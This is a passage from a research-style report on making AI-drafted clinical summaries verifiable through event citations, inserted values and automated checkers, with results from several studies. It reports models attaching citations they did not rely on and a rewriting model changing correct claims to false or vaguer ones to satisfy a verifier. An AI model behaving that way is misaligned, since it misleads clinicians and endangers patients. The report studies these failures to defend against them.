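However, the constraint should not apply to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) describes a test in which software restricted nine models to a fixed list of 109 labels for clinical terms. Two of the models normally write out their reasoning before answering, and the constraint forced that reasoning into the label format too. The researchers added a version in which these two models reasoned freely and the constraint applied only to the answer.

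### Software that writes the pointer or the quotation

In some systems, software rather than the model produces the final form of the citation. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes how a developer can supply a document as separate blocks. If each block contains one event, the system returns the number and original text of the block cited for a passage, and the hospital's software can convert the number into an event ID. Anthropic guarantees that these pointers are valid and reports that, in its own evaluations, the feature was significantly more likely to cite the most relevant quotes than prompting alone.

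The feature doesn't guarantee that a claim will have a citation. Anthropic warns that a prompt demanding only JSON may produce few or no citations. It recommends asking for one line per field instead, and tells developers to check that each field has a value and at least one citation. A schema with a required citation list is stricter because it forces the model to cite something.

A system can also prevent altered quotations by copying the quoted text directly from the source. *Deterministic Quoting*, by engineers at the medical device design company Invetech, describes software that gives each section of the source a unique reference string. The model writes this string together with the quotation. The software then discards the model's version of the quoted text, looks up the string and inserts the original. If the string matches nothing, the quotation is invalid. Readers see the inserted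 text in a blue box and the model's own prose outside it.

This ensures that quotations match their source word for word, which is useful for notes, where dropping one word can turn "no evidence of pneumonia" into "evidence of pneumonia". The model can still choose an irrelevant quotation or misdescribe a relevant one, so how often the quoted text supports the claim beside it must be measured separately.

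### Numbers that the model never writes

A model can change a number even when its input contains the right one. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model given an altered drug dose sometimes "corrected" it to another value. Such a correction could be dangerous for a patient whose doctor has deliberately chosen an unusual dose.

Code can copy the values instead. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write the name of a data field wherever a value belonged. For the invented patient, the model would write:

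```
Creatinine rose from {{E01.value}} on {{E01.date}} to {{E04.value}} on {{E04.date}}.
```

Software then replaces each reference with the stored value, so the model cannot mistype a number and every value has an exact source. The model can still refer to the wrong field. If it wrote E03 instead of E04, the reader would see a creatinine of 1.1 on 4 March, which is a real result but not the latest one. The word "rose" could also be wrong, because the model still writes it.

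Three of the researchers checked 20 basketball reports written with GPT-4 and judged 99.5% of the references to be right. A program that searched the data for each value in finished text got only 46.1% of its references right, mostly because the same number can occur in many fields. Patient records also have this problem, as when "1 g" appears in both the vancomycin order (E05) and the dose given (E06).

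A designer can go further and hide the value from the model. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) does this for artificial hospital letters. The model receives only a general description of the patient's age, such as "elderly", and a placeholder marks where code will insert the exact number. A summary system could hide laboratory values in the same way, but code would then have to tell the model whether a result is high, low or rising for the model to write anything useful about it.

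Solatorio's own method is less strict. The model still writes the number but tags it with the ID of a stored value. The display software then compares the two under a rule the designer chooses. He suggests requiring an exact match for doses, though rounding may be acceptable for other figures. Untagged numbers appear without a "verified" mark. The comparison covers the number and its unit but not the surrounding words, so "potassium was 1.4 mg/dL" would pass if the model tagged it with E04. Solatorio also warns that readers may think the mark guarantees the whole sentence.

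### Citing while writing or afterwards

In all the outputs above, the model cites events as it writes. LCDS, a system for drafting discharge summaries, instead lets the model finish the text and then looks for events that support each sentence.

In *LCDS*, Yuan, Rui and colleagues (2025) first control what the model reads. They compared 500 records from 15 hospital departments with doctors' discharge summaries to learn which document and field usually supplied each part of a summary. For a new patient, the software takes the text for each part from its most common source, or from the next most common if that field is missing. This keeps the input short, but the model may never receive a fact recorded in an unusual place.

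They also control how the model writes, using rules they made with medical experts for each part of the summary. Under these rules, the model extracts names, summarises medical histories, judges test results, infers the course of an illness, and gives advice from a medical knowledge base. Doctors can edit the rules, for instance to require eye-pressure results.

The system adds citations only after it has drafted the text. The software numbers the sentences of the patient's record, and GPT-4o returns the numbers of those that support each drafted sentence. A doctor can click on a drafted sentence to see its sources highlighted, and can correct the text. The corrected summaries become training data. Advice from the knowledge base may have no source in the patient's record, in which case it should have no citation.

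Yuan and colleagues tested the system on 150 records, and medical experts scored the summaries out of 100. GPT-4o scored 31.4 with a prompt to reason step by step and 52.6 inside LCDS. A much smaller model they fine-tuned for the task scored 79.5 inside LCDS. They conclude that LCDS significantly reduces hallucinations, but the scores mix accuracy with completeness, standardisation and practicality, and they give no separate count of hallucinations. GPT-4o added the citations after the text was finished, so they can't have caused the improvement, which must have come from the selected input, the rules or both.

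Soni and Demner-Fushman compared the two orders directly, on 100 questions in the style of patients' questions about a hospital stay. Each question came with an excerpt from the patient's notes, and clinicians had marked the sentences that were essential to an answer. Three open models cited while writing, or answered first and added citations in a second step. In another version, they saw only sentences that software had selected for similarity to the question. The scores (F1) show how well the cited sentences matched the essential ones:

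| Model | Cited while writing | Answered first | Saw only selected sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.7 | 47.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama 4 | 50.0 | 51.8 | 42.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 42.4 | 47.7 | 42.2 |

Answering first gave the best score for every model. The gain came from finding more of the essential sentences, but a larger share of the citations pointed to inessential ones. For Mixtral, recall rose from 33.3% to 45.9% while precision fell from 58.2% to 49.7%. None of these scores is impressive, given that a simple program that copied the sentences most similar to the question, without a language model, scored 46.2.

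These scores measure whether the model cited the important sentences, not whether the answer agreed with them. The model sometimes cited relevant sentences but misreported them. One answer attributed a patient's antibiotics to "a chest x-ray that indicated low oxygen levels", which a chest x-ray can't show. The 2026 edition of the contest based on this dataset has separate tasks for writing an answer and for matching the sentences of a finished answer to the notes, according to *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026).

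Outside medicine, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, also favour adding citations after the answer is written for high-stakes uses. Human reviewers judged 78% of answers fully supported when citations were added afterwards and 69% when they were added during writing. However, the two groups of methods differed in more than timing; one method that cited afterwards also searched for more evidence and verified its citations. The automatic scores are hard to interpret because Saxena and colleagues define "coverage" and "recall" almost identically, yet report 27% coverage and a combined score of 94% on one dataset. That combined score would be impossible if recall were also 27%.

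For patient records, citing while writing seems the better default for results and doses, because the software can then constrain the IDs or insert the values. Prose based on notes may gain more from a second pass, which can find supporting sentences that the model did not cite the first time. The second pass must be allowed to return no source, because if it has to find one for every sentence, it will attach sources to unsupported claims, such as the claim that contrast damaged the kidneys.

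### Whether a citation shows what the model used

A citation can be correct and still misrepresent where a claim came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on that source to write it. A model may instead write a statement from what it learned in training and then attach a source that fits, which the paper calls post-rationalization. In the paper's experiments, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

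Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with a better control. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer a question and cite its sources. Then they copied four consecutive words from one of its sentences to the end of a passage it hadn't cited, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. When they added the four words to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

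This happened for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on the three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on the web questions. Without the added words, the model almost never cited the passage for that claim. Three related models trained with rewards for correct answers did no better, and one did slightly worse on the web questions. This makes sense because the rewards did not depend on the citations.

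Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing the passage is arguably following the instruction to answer from the passages, because the added words do appear there. Either way, the citation depended more on the wording than on the meaning. This is a problem for hospital notes, because doctors often copy text from one day's note to the next. A model may cite the latest copy of "started on antibiotics" when only the earliest shows the right date.

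For a single fact, a citation's faithfulness matters less than its correctness. If E04 shows a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL, a claim that reports this value is grounded, however the model arrived at it. Faithfulness matters more for explanations. The suspicion that contrast harms kidneys is common in medical writing, so a model could take that explanation from its training and add citations to the scan and the creatinine result afterwards. A reader who sees two real events cited might think the model had found the cause in the record.

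A separate citation step looks for evidence that supports each statement, which may not be the evidence the model used to write it. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes systems that try to identify what the model used by tracing a statement to its sources through internal signals, such as attention patterns, but this takes more computation.

### Tests of the citation rule

No published experiment with patient records appears to have measured the effect of a citation rule alone. To do that, researchers would have to change only the rule and then count the hallucinations and omissions.

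Soni and Demner-Fushman's data come closest to showing how a request for citations affects the text. When the models answered first, their prompt asked only for an answer, so those answers can be roughly compared with the ones that contained citations. The answers written without citations were slightly more similar to the clinicians' answers, by less than one point out of 100 for each model. The answers with citations scored about one point higher on an automatic estimate of whether the essential note sentences and the question supported the text. These differences are too small to mean much with 100 cases, and neither score counts invented facts.

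Invetech reports a much larger effect. Its engineers compared an ordinary question-answering system built on GPT-4 with a version that used their quotation method. Hallucinations in the model's own prose fell from 12% to 2%, and the share of questions answered rose from 83% to 88%. The test had 60 cases, so this is a drop from about seven hallucinations to one, and chance could explain part of it. The engineers also changed how the software divided the documents and what the prompt contained, so the result is encouraging but doesn't isolate the effect of requiring citations. They did not publish the data.

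The cleanest comparison comes from Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, who gave GPT-3.5 the same data with and without the instruction to write field references. The task was to write obituaries of 167 famous scientists, with some facts deliberately altered so that the model couldn't rely on memory. They then had GPT-3.5 answer questions about each fact from the finished obituary alone:

| Prompt | Facts correct | Facts not found in the text |
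| --- | --- | --- |
| No examples, ordinary text | 69.1% | 14.1% |
| No examples, field references | 71.8% | 14.6% |
| Two examples, ordinary text | 79.3% | 5.5% |
| Two examples, field references | 78.6% | 6.8% |

The references made little difference to accuracy and seem to have caused slightly more omissions. Because GPT-3.5 is very old and an obituary is much simpler than a hospital stay, the result may not apply to current clinical systems.

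Changing the supplied data has a larger measured effect than changing the citation rule. *UTSA-NLP at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (2025) reports an overall score of 74.58 on the same kind of patient questions when the model received only the sentences that experts had marked as essential. Versions of the system that had some components removed and had to select sentences themselves scored below 30. This comparison overstates the benefit of expert selection, because the score partly measures whether the model cites those same sentences. In Soni and Demner-Fushman's test, selection by software gave worse results than supplying the whole excerpt, so restricting the input helps only if the selection is good.

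The missing experiment would not be hard to run. One model could summarise the same records under four prompts, with and without the supplied-data rule and with and without required citations. Clinicians would count hallucinations and omissions with the citations removed, so that they couldn't tell which prompt had produced which summary. Until someone does this, the case for requiring citations rests much more on making errors easier to find than on preventing them.

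### What the rules cost

Strict rules make models refuse more often. In Khan and Bhuyan's tests, Qwen2.5-7B replied "I don't know" to between 17% and 37% of questions, depending on the set, and one of the related models did so for 52% in one set. Some of these refusals were surely right, since a keyword search had picked the passages and may have missed the answer. The rates come from small models and would probably differ for current ones, but any hospital that adopts such a rule should count how often the system declines to answer questions whose answers are in the record.

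A model that must cite every sentence may also drop claims that are hard to cite. A creatinine result has an obvious event to cite, but "the patient is slowly improving" may depend on a dozen events and a doctor's impression. Allowing only one citation per sentence makes this worse, because even a rise in creatinine needs two events. The format should therefore always allow several.

The supplied-data rule also excludes some of the clinical inference that *Beyond Literal Summarization* considers legitimate. A system could put interpretations in a separate field, where the model labels them as such and lists the events they are based on. "Creatinine rose after a contrast CT and a dose of vancomycin (E01, E02, E04, E06)" gives the doctor the relevant facts without asserting a cause.

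The prose can also get worse. A list of separate claims is easy to check but tiring to read, and if another model call turns it into paragraphs, that call can introduce errors. Field references may make the writing clumsier too. In the basketball reports, GPT-4's overlap with human wording (BLEU) fell from 9.1 to 7.0 when it had to write references directly. Most of the loss disappeared when it wrote ordinary text first and converted it afterwards, but this roughly doubles the amount of text the model has to produce.

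IDs also take up space in the input. The median patient in Kiiskinen and colleagues' system had 3,608 items, so at three tokens per label the IDs would take about 11,000 tokens. The long identifiers that hospital servers use would take several times as many and would be easier to miscopy. Short labels such as E04 are better, with the software keeping a table that links them to the full identifiers.

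## Checking a draft's citations automatically

Software can guarantee that every ID in a draft points to a real event, but the sentence citing that event may still be wrong. A checker therefore needs to compare each claim with the events it cites. Fixed rules can do part of this with little compute and give the same answer every time. A clinician or a model judge handles questions of meaning.

### The checking procedure

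```
1. Split the draft into claims, each with its cited event IDs.
2. Reference check. For each claim, test that:
     a. it cites at least one event
     b. every cited ID exists in the supplied data
     c. every cited event belongs to this patient and encounter
     d. every value, unit and time in the claim matches a cited event
     e. every cited event has the status that the claim needs
3. Support check. For each claim that passed step 2, ask:
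     do the cited events together establish the claim?
4. Delete, rewrite or flag each claim that failed.
   Send every rewritten claim back to step 1.
```

Splitting a draft into claims is easy if the model filled in a schema with one field per claim, though the model can still put two claims in one field. Free prose needs a separate program or model to split it, and that step introduces errors.

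The program checks that each cited event comes from the right patient and the right encounter, meaning a single hospital stay or visit. A creatinine result from an admission three years ago may belong to the right patient but still be wrong for a summary of the current stay. Claims that are explicitly about the past need an exception to the encounter check.

The program matches values by looking in the cited events for each number, unit and date in the claim. Even if it allows for unit conversions, it will flag some true claims. For example, "Creatinine rose by 0.5 mg/dL (E01, E04)" is right, but neither event contains 0.5.

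Five claims about the invented patient show what each step catches:

| Claim | Reference check | Support check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Creatinine rose from 0.9 mg/dL on 2 March to 1.4 mg/dL on 5 March (E01, E04) | Passes | Passes |
| The patient received a second dose of vancomycin at 22:15 on 3 March (E09) | Fails: no such event | Not reached |
| Two doses of vancomycin given (E05, E06) | Fails: E05 is an order | Not reached |
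| No fever (E07) | Passes | Fails: the temperature was 38.6 °C |
| Contrast damaged the kidneys (E02, E04) | Passes | Fails: neither event records a cause |

For the creatinine claim, the rules confirm both values, both dates and the unit, which leaves only the word "rose" for the support check.

The status test catches the claim about two doses because "given" requires a record of each dose and E05 is only an order. The test works when the wording is clear. "Vancomycin 1 g every 12 hours from 3 March (E05)" could describe an order or a treatment, so the program would have to leave it to the support check.

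"No fever" contains no number, date or drug status to compare, so it passes the rules. A designer could add a rule that a temperature of 38 °C or more counts as fever, but many other clinical words would need rules too. Even a normal reading in E07 would have shown only that the patient had no fever at 07:30.

The contrast claim is the hardest to catch, because a model judge may accept it as medically plausible. The prompt should therefore instruct the judge to check whether the cited events establish the claim and to ignore how likely the claim is in general.

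### Checking with rules alone

Some designers avoid model judges because a judge can also hallucinate and may give a different verdict on a second run. Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, built a checker that uses fixed rules. It reduces a summary to propositions with four parts: an entity, an attribute, a value and a time. The invented patient's last kidney test would become (creatinine, laboratory value, 1.4 mg/dL, 5 March).

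The program makes propositions from the patient's record in the same way. It splits the record's documents into sentences, finds the diagnoses, drugs, procedures and tests, and maps them to standard medical codes. Much of the structured data that the checker compares therefore comes from text it has processed itself. On a subset that clinicians checked, 95.8% of extracted propositions were correct, and the program found 92.9% of those it should have found.

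For each summary proposition, the software selects the record proposition closest in meaning, using a small language model that converts text into numbers but writes nothing. Six checks follow:

| Check | What it flags |
| --- | --- |
| Negation | The summary reports something that the record denies, or the reverse |
| Numbers | A different value or unit for the same item |
| Time | Events in a different order from the record |
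| Exclusivity | Two states that can't coexist, such as "intubated" and "breathing room air" |
| Implication | A missing consequence, such as pneumonia without antibiotics |
| Presence | An important item in the record that the summary leaves out |

A proposition that fails any check gets the verdict "Not Supported".

Zeba and colleagues tested the checker on 3,786 propositions from 104 summaries of intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III, an older release of the Boston research database. They report a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82. Those scores describe the "Supported" verdict, so they measure how well the checker recognises good claims. The counts behind them show how well it finds bad ones:

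| | Flagged | Passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported propositions (944) | 656 | 288 |
| Supported propositions (2,842) | 502 | 2,340 |

The checker caught 69% of the unsupported propositions and let 288 through. Of its 1,158 flags, 57% were right.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. A quarter of the propositions counted as unsupported, yet two clinicians scored 97 of the 104 summaries at 4 or 5 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Zeba and colleagues also report that the share of supported propositions that passed fell every time they removed a single check, including from 0.82 to 0.66 when they removed the check on numbers. This is puzzling because removing a check can only turn flags into passes, so the share should have risen or stayed the same.

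Event citations would remove one source of error in this design, the search for a matching proposition, by specifying which event to check. The sentence "Creatinine was 1.4 mg/dL on 5 March" resembles E03, a result of 1.1 from the day before, almost as closely as it resembles E04, the correct match. If the software picks E03, it will report a mismatch in a correct sentence.

Rules can also query the hospital's own tables. The system in *Dossier: Fact Checking in Electronic Health Records While Preserving Patient Privacy* has a language model turn each claim into a database query, without showing the model the patient's record. A doctor can then look at the rows the query returns. For the claim about two doses of vancomycin, a query for doses given would return only E06. The query is the weak point, because a badly written one could also return the orders.

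### Model judges that search the record

A model judge can handle claims that rules can't, such as "no fever" and the claim about contrast. The most thoroughly tested system of this kind for patient records comes from Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*. It works without citations. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, splits the summary into claims and the patient's notes into facts. For each claim, a search program retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts, and the same model then gives one of three verdicts:

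- Supported, if the facts fully support the claim.
- Not Supported, if they contradict it or support only part of it.
- Not Addressed, if they don't mention it.

One summary claimed that doctors had intubated a patient "due to worsening septic shock". The retrieved nursing notes recorded that they had intubated him for procedures, and the judge marked the claim Not Supported. Like "contrast damaged the kidneys", the claim attached an invented cause to a real event. This error was easier to catch because the notes gave a different reason for the intubation, while the fictional record gives no cause for the kidney damage.

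VeriFact searches the whole record, so it tests whether the record supports a claim, not whether the claim's citation is correct. If a draft cited the order, E05, for the dose given at 10:15, VeriFact would accept the claim because E06 supports it, but a citation check would reject it. The two methods can be combined, so that when a true claim cites the wrong ID, the search suggests the correct event.

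To test the system, Chung and colleagues collected model-written and doctor-written accounts of the hospital stays of 100 MIMIC-III patients. They divided each text twice, once into sentences and once into smaller claims, which gave 13,290 statements. Three clinicians judged each statement against the notes, and the majority verdict became the reference, with a further review where all three disagreed. The first round alone took 25 clinicians 1,618 hours. These are the results for the model-written texts:

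| Unit | Clinicians' agreement with each other | VeriFact's agreement with the reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Smaller claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |

The later journal version reports 93.2%, according to HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026). The matching dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), has 13,070 statements and includes verdicts from nine open models.

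The two columns measure different things, so comparing them directly doesn't support Chung and colleagues' suggestion that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician at this task. The first column compares individual clinicians with one another, and the second compares VeriFact with a majority vote, which is less noisy than any individual. We can roughly correct for this by assuming that there are only two verdicts and that clinicians make independent errors. Two clinicians who were each right 94% of the time would then agree on about 89% of claims (0.94² + 0.06²), close to the observed 88.5%. The 84.7% agreement on sentences implies that each clinician was right about 92% of the time. On these assumptions, VeriFact is about level with a single clinician on sentences and somewhat worse on smaller claims, which is still impressive for a system that needs no clinician time.

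Clinicians also agreed much less on the claims that matter most. When at least one clinician had marked a small claim from a model-written text Not Supported, pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. If three clinicians split two to one, one of the three possible pairs agrees, or 33%, so all three can rarely have rejected the same claim. Any score for catching unsupported claims is therefore measured against labels that clinicians themselves dispute.

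The search strongly affects the verdicts. With the best search method and whole sentences, chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.64 with five retrieved facts to 0.92 with 50. A judge given too little of the record can't find the support for true claims and flags them. A judge given only the cited events has the same problem if the model cited too few.

Splitting text into facts also caused errors. One summary listed several tests and then several conditions that they had ruled out. The model paired a test with the wrong condition, claiming that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eyes. *FactEHR*, a dataset of 2,168 clinical notes split into facts by different models, showed large differences between the models. Gemini's facts were mostly relevant and correct, while Llama 3 produced fewer facts and was less consistent. Splitting by sentence avoids the pairing problem,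 but a sentence may be only half right. In doctor-written text, 19.8% of the sentences were instructions, questions or fragments that were neither true nor false.

VeriFact's agreement with the reference was only 79.2% on the smaller claims in doctor-written texts, even after Chung and colleagues merged the two negative verdicts. The doctors had drawn on conversations and other records that the dataset lacks. A hospital would have the same problem if it ran the checker after a doctor edited the draft, because anything the doctor added from memory would look unsupported. It makes more sense to check the model's draft first and label later additions as human-written.

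### Juries of models

Using several judges can reduce the effect of one model's mistakes. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) combined the votes of ten models in a narrower test. Senior physicians chose three key facts for each of 30 Stanford inpatients, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up. Each model judged whether a discharge summary included each fact, and the majority decided. One reason for this design is that it avoids splitting the summary into facts, since some models find up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others.

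Seven physicians judged the same summaries, which came from two systems. The comparison uses Cohen's kappa, where 0% is chance-level agreement and 100% is perfect agreement. On summaries written with GPT-4o, the jury's kappa against the physicians' majority was 81%. A single physician averaged 67% against the majority of the other six, a fairer baseline than the one for VeriFact. On summaries written with DeepSeek-R1, the jury scored 75%, about 2 points above a single physician.

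Grolleau and colleagues conclude that the jury is not inferior to one physician, meaning that its kappa is at most 10 points lower. The data support this for the GPT-4o summaries. For the DeepSeek-R1 summaries, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −11 to 15 points, which extends past the limit of −10. That is hard to reconcile with their reported p-value below 0.001. With only 90 key facts, neither result is precise.

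The jury's task also differs from a support check. The jury checked whether summaries contained required facts, so the kappa of 81% doesn't show how well it would detect an invented one. A summary could contain all three key facts and still include a made-up dose of vancomycin. The jury voted separately on whether each summary contradicted a key fact, but the seven physicians didn't judge those verdicts.

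The closest test of a jury as a support check is *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, which had five models judge whether facts in summaries of cancer research were true to the original title and abstract. The models agreed best with human experts (kappa 67%) when a fact needed four of the five votes to pass. Adding models reduced the share of hallucinations that got through. A hospital can choose how many votes to require. A stricter rule lets fewer unsupported claims pass but flags more supported ones.

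In *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in healthcare, Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026) describe a study in which single models that reasoned step by step judged summaries of patient records more reliably than a jury of models. The best judge took 22 seconds per summary, while physicians took about 10 minutes. The review finds that model judges come closest to clinicians on objective questions such as factual accuracy, but recommends using them only to support human review.

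### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate checker can raise mostly false flags, because unsupported claims are rare. For example, if 30 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, a checker might catch 27 of them and wrongly flag 5% of the other 970, which is about 49. Only 27 of its roughly 76 flags (36%) would then be correct.

In general, if p is the share of claims that are unsupported, s the share of those that the checker catches, and f the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags, then

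share of flags that are right = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

With s at 90% and f at 5%, the result depends heavily on how often the draft is wrong:

| Unsupported claims per 1,000 | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 225 | 38 | 86% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 30 | 27 | 49 | 36% |
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 15% |

When a better model writes the draft, fewer propositions are unsupported, so a clinician can trust each flag from the same checker less. When a quarter of the propositions were unsupported, 57% of the flags from Zeba and colleagues' checker were correct. If only 3% had been unsupported and the checker's error rates had stayed the same, about 11% of its flags would have been correct.

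This arithmetic applies mainly to the support check. A missing ID is always a real fault, so missing-ID flags are correct however rare they are. It makes sense to show the two kinds of flag separately, because a doctor who sees two false alarms for every real error may start to ignore both kinds.

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid measured the effect in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026). Their sources were four guidelines of the European Society of Cardiology, not patient records. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into claims and compared each one with five retrieved guideline passages. The team ran this with four ways of searching the guidelines, three times each, and then audited all 606 flags by hand:

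| What the flagged claim was | Flags |
| --- | --- |
| A true hallucination, contradicting the guideline | 284 |
| Correct, and flagged by mistake | 235 |
| Correct by another source and not contradicted by the guideline | 50 |
| Based on a different version of the guideline | 37 |

Between 44.7% and 50.6% of the verifier's flags were true hallucinations, depending on the search method. The verifier accepted 14,274 claims, so it can have wrongly flagged only about 2% of the correct ones. About half its flags were still wrong because there were so few hallucinations to find.

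The verifier also missed many errors. A clinician who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts found that five were wrong. After adjusting for how the sample was chosen, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). That would be about 450 missed errors, compared with 284 caught, though the interval allows for fewer than 100.

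A second judge can remove some false flags, but real judges share many of their mistakes, which limits the benefit. In the worked example, a second judge with the same error rates as the first checker but independent mistakes would confirm about 24 of the 27 right flags and only 2 or 3 of the wrong ones. More than 90% of the remaining flags would be right. When GPT-5.4 re-examined the cardiology flags, it confirmed 82% of the true hallucinations but also 48% of the correct claims that the first verifier had flagged by mistake. Keeping only the flags that both models raised would have increased the share of flags that were true hallucinations from 47% to 61%.

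Disagreement between judges may be more useful for deciding which claims a person should read. Among the accepted claims in the clinician's sample, 3 of the 11 that the second judge disputed were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89.

### Errors introduced by correction

False flags are more serious when software rewrites the flagged claims, because it may change text that was right. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 rewrote each answer to fix the flagged claims, and the verifier checked the new version, for up to three rounds. Among the claims that the verifier still rejected in the final answers, 49 were real errors, and the rewriting had introduced 17 of them (35%).

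Most of the errors introduced by rewriting began when the verifier flagged a correct claim. Masimov and colleagues grouped repeated flags of the same claim, which left 160 distinct claims. Rewriting introduced a new error in 19 of these, and 15 of the 19 had originally been correct. The rewriting model receives an objection and instructions to fix it. If the objection is mistaken, the easiest way to pass the verifier's check is to write something false or make the claim vaguer.

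The same could happen with a patient record. Suppose the checker compares "Creatinine was 1.4 mg/dL on 5 March" with E03 instead of E04 and reports a mismatch because E03 gives 1.1. The model changes the number to 1.1, and the checker compares the new sentence with E03 again and passes it, leaving a wrong value in the draft with no flag.

Correction helped overall. Of the 59 distinct claims that were true hallucinations, 38 ended up correct. Masimov and colleagues report genuine errors in only 1.7% of final answers, but that figure covers only claims the verifier was still rejecting. Errors the verifier had accepted would add to that figure, and the clinician's sample suggests there may be many more of them.

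A study of cancer guidelines found less harm. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, used GPT-4o to write answers from retrieved passages, check each fact and rewrite the ones it judged false. Human experts rated the results on four sets of questions:

| Question set | Share of flags that were right | Share of wrong facts caught | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
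| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prostate cancer (50) | 66% | 78% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer (60) | 100% | 47% | 10% | 0% |
| Real tumour-board cases (40) | 85% | 46% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology (65) | 86% | 52% | 7.7% | 3% |

These flags were right much more often than those in the cardiology study, though the 100% figure comes from flags in only about seven answers. The two studies also produced their answers differently and counted different things as errors, so the gap doesn't show that one checker is better. On three of the four sets, about half of the wrong facts went unflagged.

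Vladika and colleagues could trade missed errors for false flags by changing the prompt. With no worked examples, the checker caught only 44% of wrong facts, but 95% of its flags were right. With four examples, it caught 78%, and 61% of its flags were right. They chose the second setting, reasoning that the rewriting step can dismiss false flags. It often did dismiss them, but in the tumour-board cases the model made 17% of the wrongly flagged facts false when it rewrote them. Using this setting is riskier for a patient's record, where the wrongly flagged fact may be a dose.

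A cautious design would therefore limit what software may change without human review. The software can delete the claim that cites E09, since nothing in the record supports it, and log the deletion in case the claim was true. It can replace the claim about two doses with a fixed sentence filled in from E06: "Vancomycin 1 g given at 10:15 on 3 March." The claims about fever and contrast failed a judgment that may be mistaken, so the system should leave their wording unchanged, flag them, and show them to the doctor beside the cited events.

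## How often cited evidence fails to support the claim

The checks in the previous section flag possible errors in individual drafts, and running them on hundreds of drafts gives error rates. Two evaluations from 2026 report such rates for recent models. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had AI systems audit hospital records and cite the evidence for their findings. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had models answer clinical questions and attach a quotation to every claim.

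In both evaluations, nearly all citations from the stronger models pointed to real evidence. In the audits, the cited evidence failed to support 3% to 13% of claims. In the quotation test, even the eleven models that quoted reliably failed to fully support between a fifth and two-thirds of their claims, mostly because the quotation covered only part of the claim.

### Measures of citation quality

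Four measures recur in these studies under various names:

```
identifier precision  = cited IDs that point to real, retrieved data / all cited IDs
citation coverage     = claims with at least one citation / all claims
claim-level precision = claims that their cited evidence supports / all claims judged
supported share       = claims both cited and fully supported / all claims
```

They can differ widely. The five claims about the invented patient in the previous section, plus an uncited sixth, "The patient is slowly improving," contain eight citations, counting E04 twice, and only E09 points to nothing.

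| Measure | Count | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifier precision | 7 of 8 citations | 88% |
| Citation coverage | 5 of 6 claims | 83% |
| Claim-level precision, cited claims only | 1 of 5 claims | 20% |
| Supported share | 1 of 6 claims | 17% |

The draft scores 88% on its identifiers, but only one claim in six is properly supported. The supported share is the product of the two figures above it (5/6 × 1/5), so it falls when a model omits citations or cites the wrong evidence.

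Studies differ in how they treat uncited claims. Chatrath and colleagues count them as unsupported, which makes their claim-level precision nearly the same as the supported share. Zhang and colleagues report separate rates for cited claims and for all claims. None of the four measures penalises omissions, so a draft with only one easily supported claim could score 100% on all of them.

### Citations in audits of hospital records

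CliniCARE-Bench has 25 audit questions written by clinicians, each applied to 30 patients in MIMIC-IV, for 750 cases. One question that would suit the invented patient is whether acute kidney injury developed within 48 hours of a CT scan. The criteria require a creatinine at least 0.3 mg/dL above the patient's baseline, or at least 1.5 times that baseline. E04 is 0.5 mg/dL above E01 and came 40 hours after the scan, so the answer is yes if E01 is the baseline. The instructions require the system to describe the injury as following the scan, not as caused by the contrast.

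The system retrieves laboratory results, doses, notes and other data with tools that cover one patient at a time, instead of receiving the record in its prompt. It can also run calculations and read a shared collection of guidelines and policies. The software logs every tool call, and web search is off. The system then writes a report with its evidence and a verdict of yes, no, or one of two kinds of "cannot tell".

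The reference verdict for each case was the majority vote of three models. Clinicians reviewed 70 of these verdicts and agreed with 64. The 16 systems matched the reference verdict in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases, and all of them answered "cannot tell" too rarely. The citation scores compare each report with the evidence its own system retrieved, so they don't depend on the reference verdicts.

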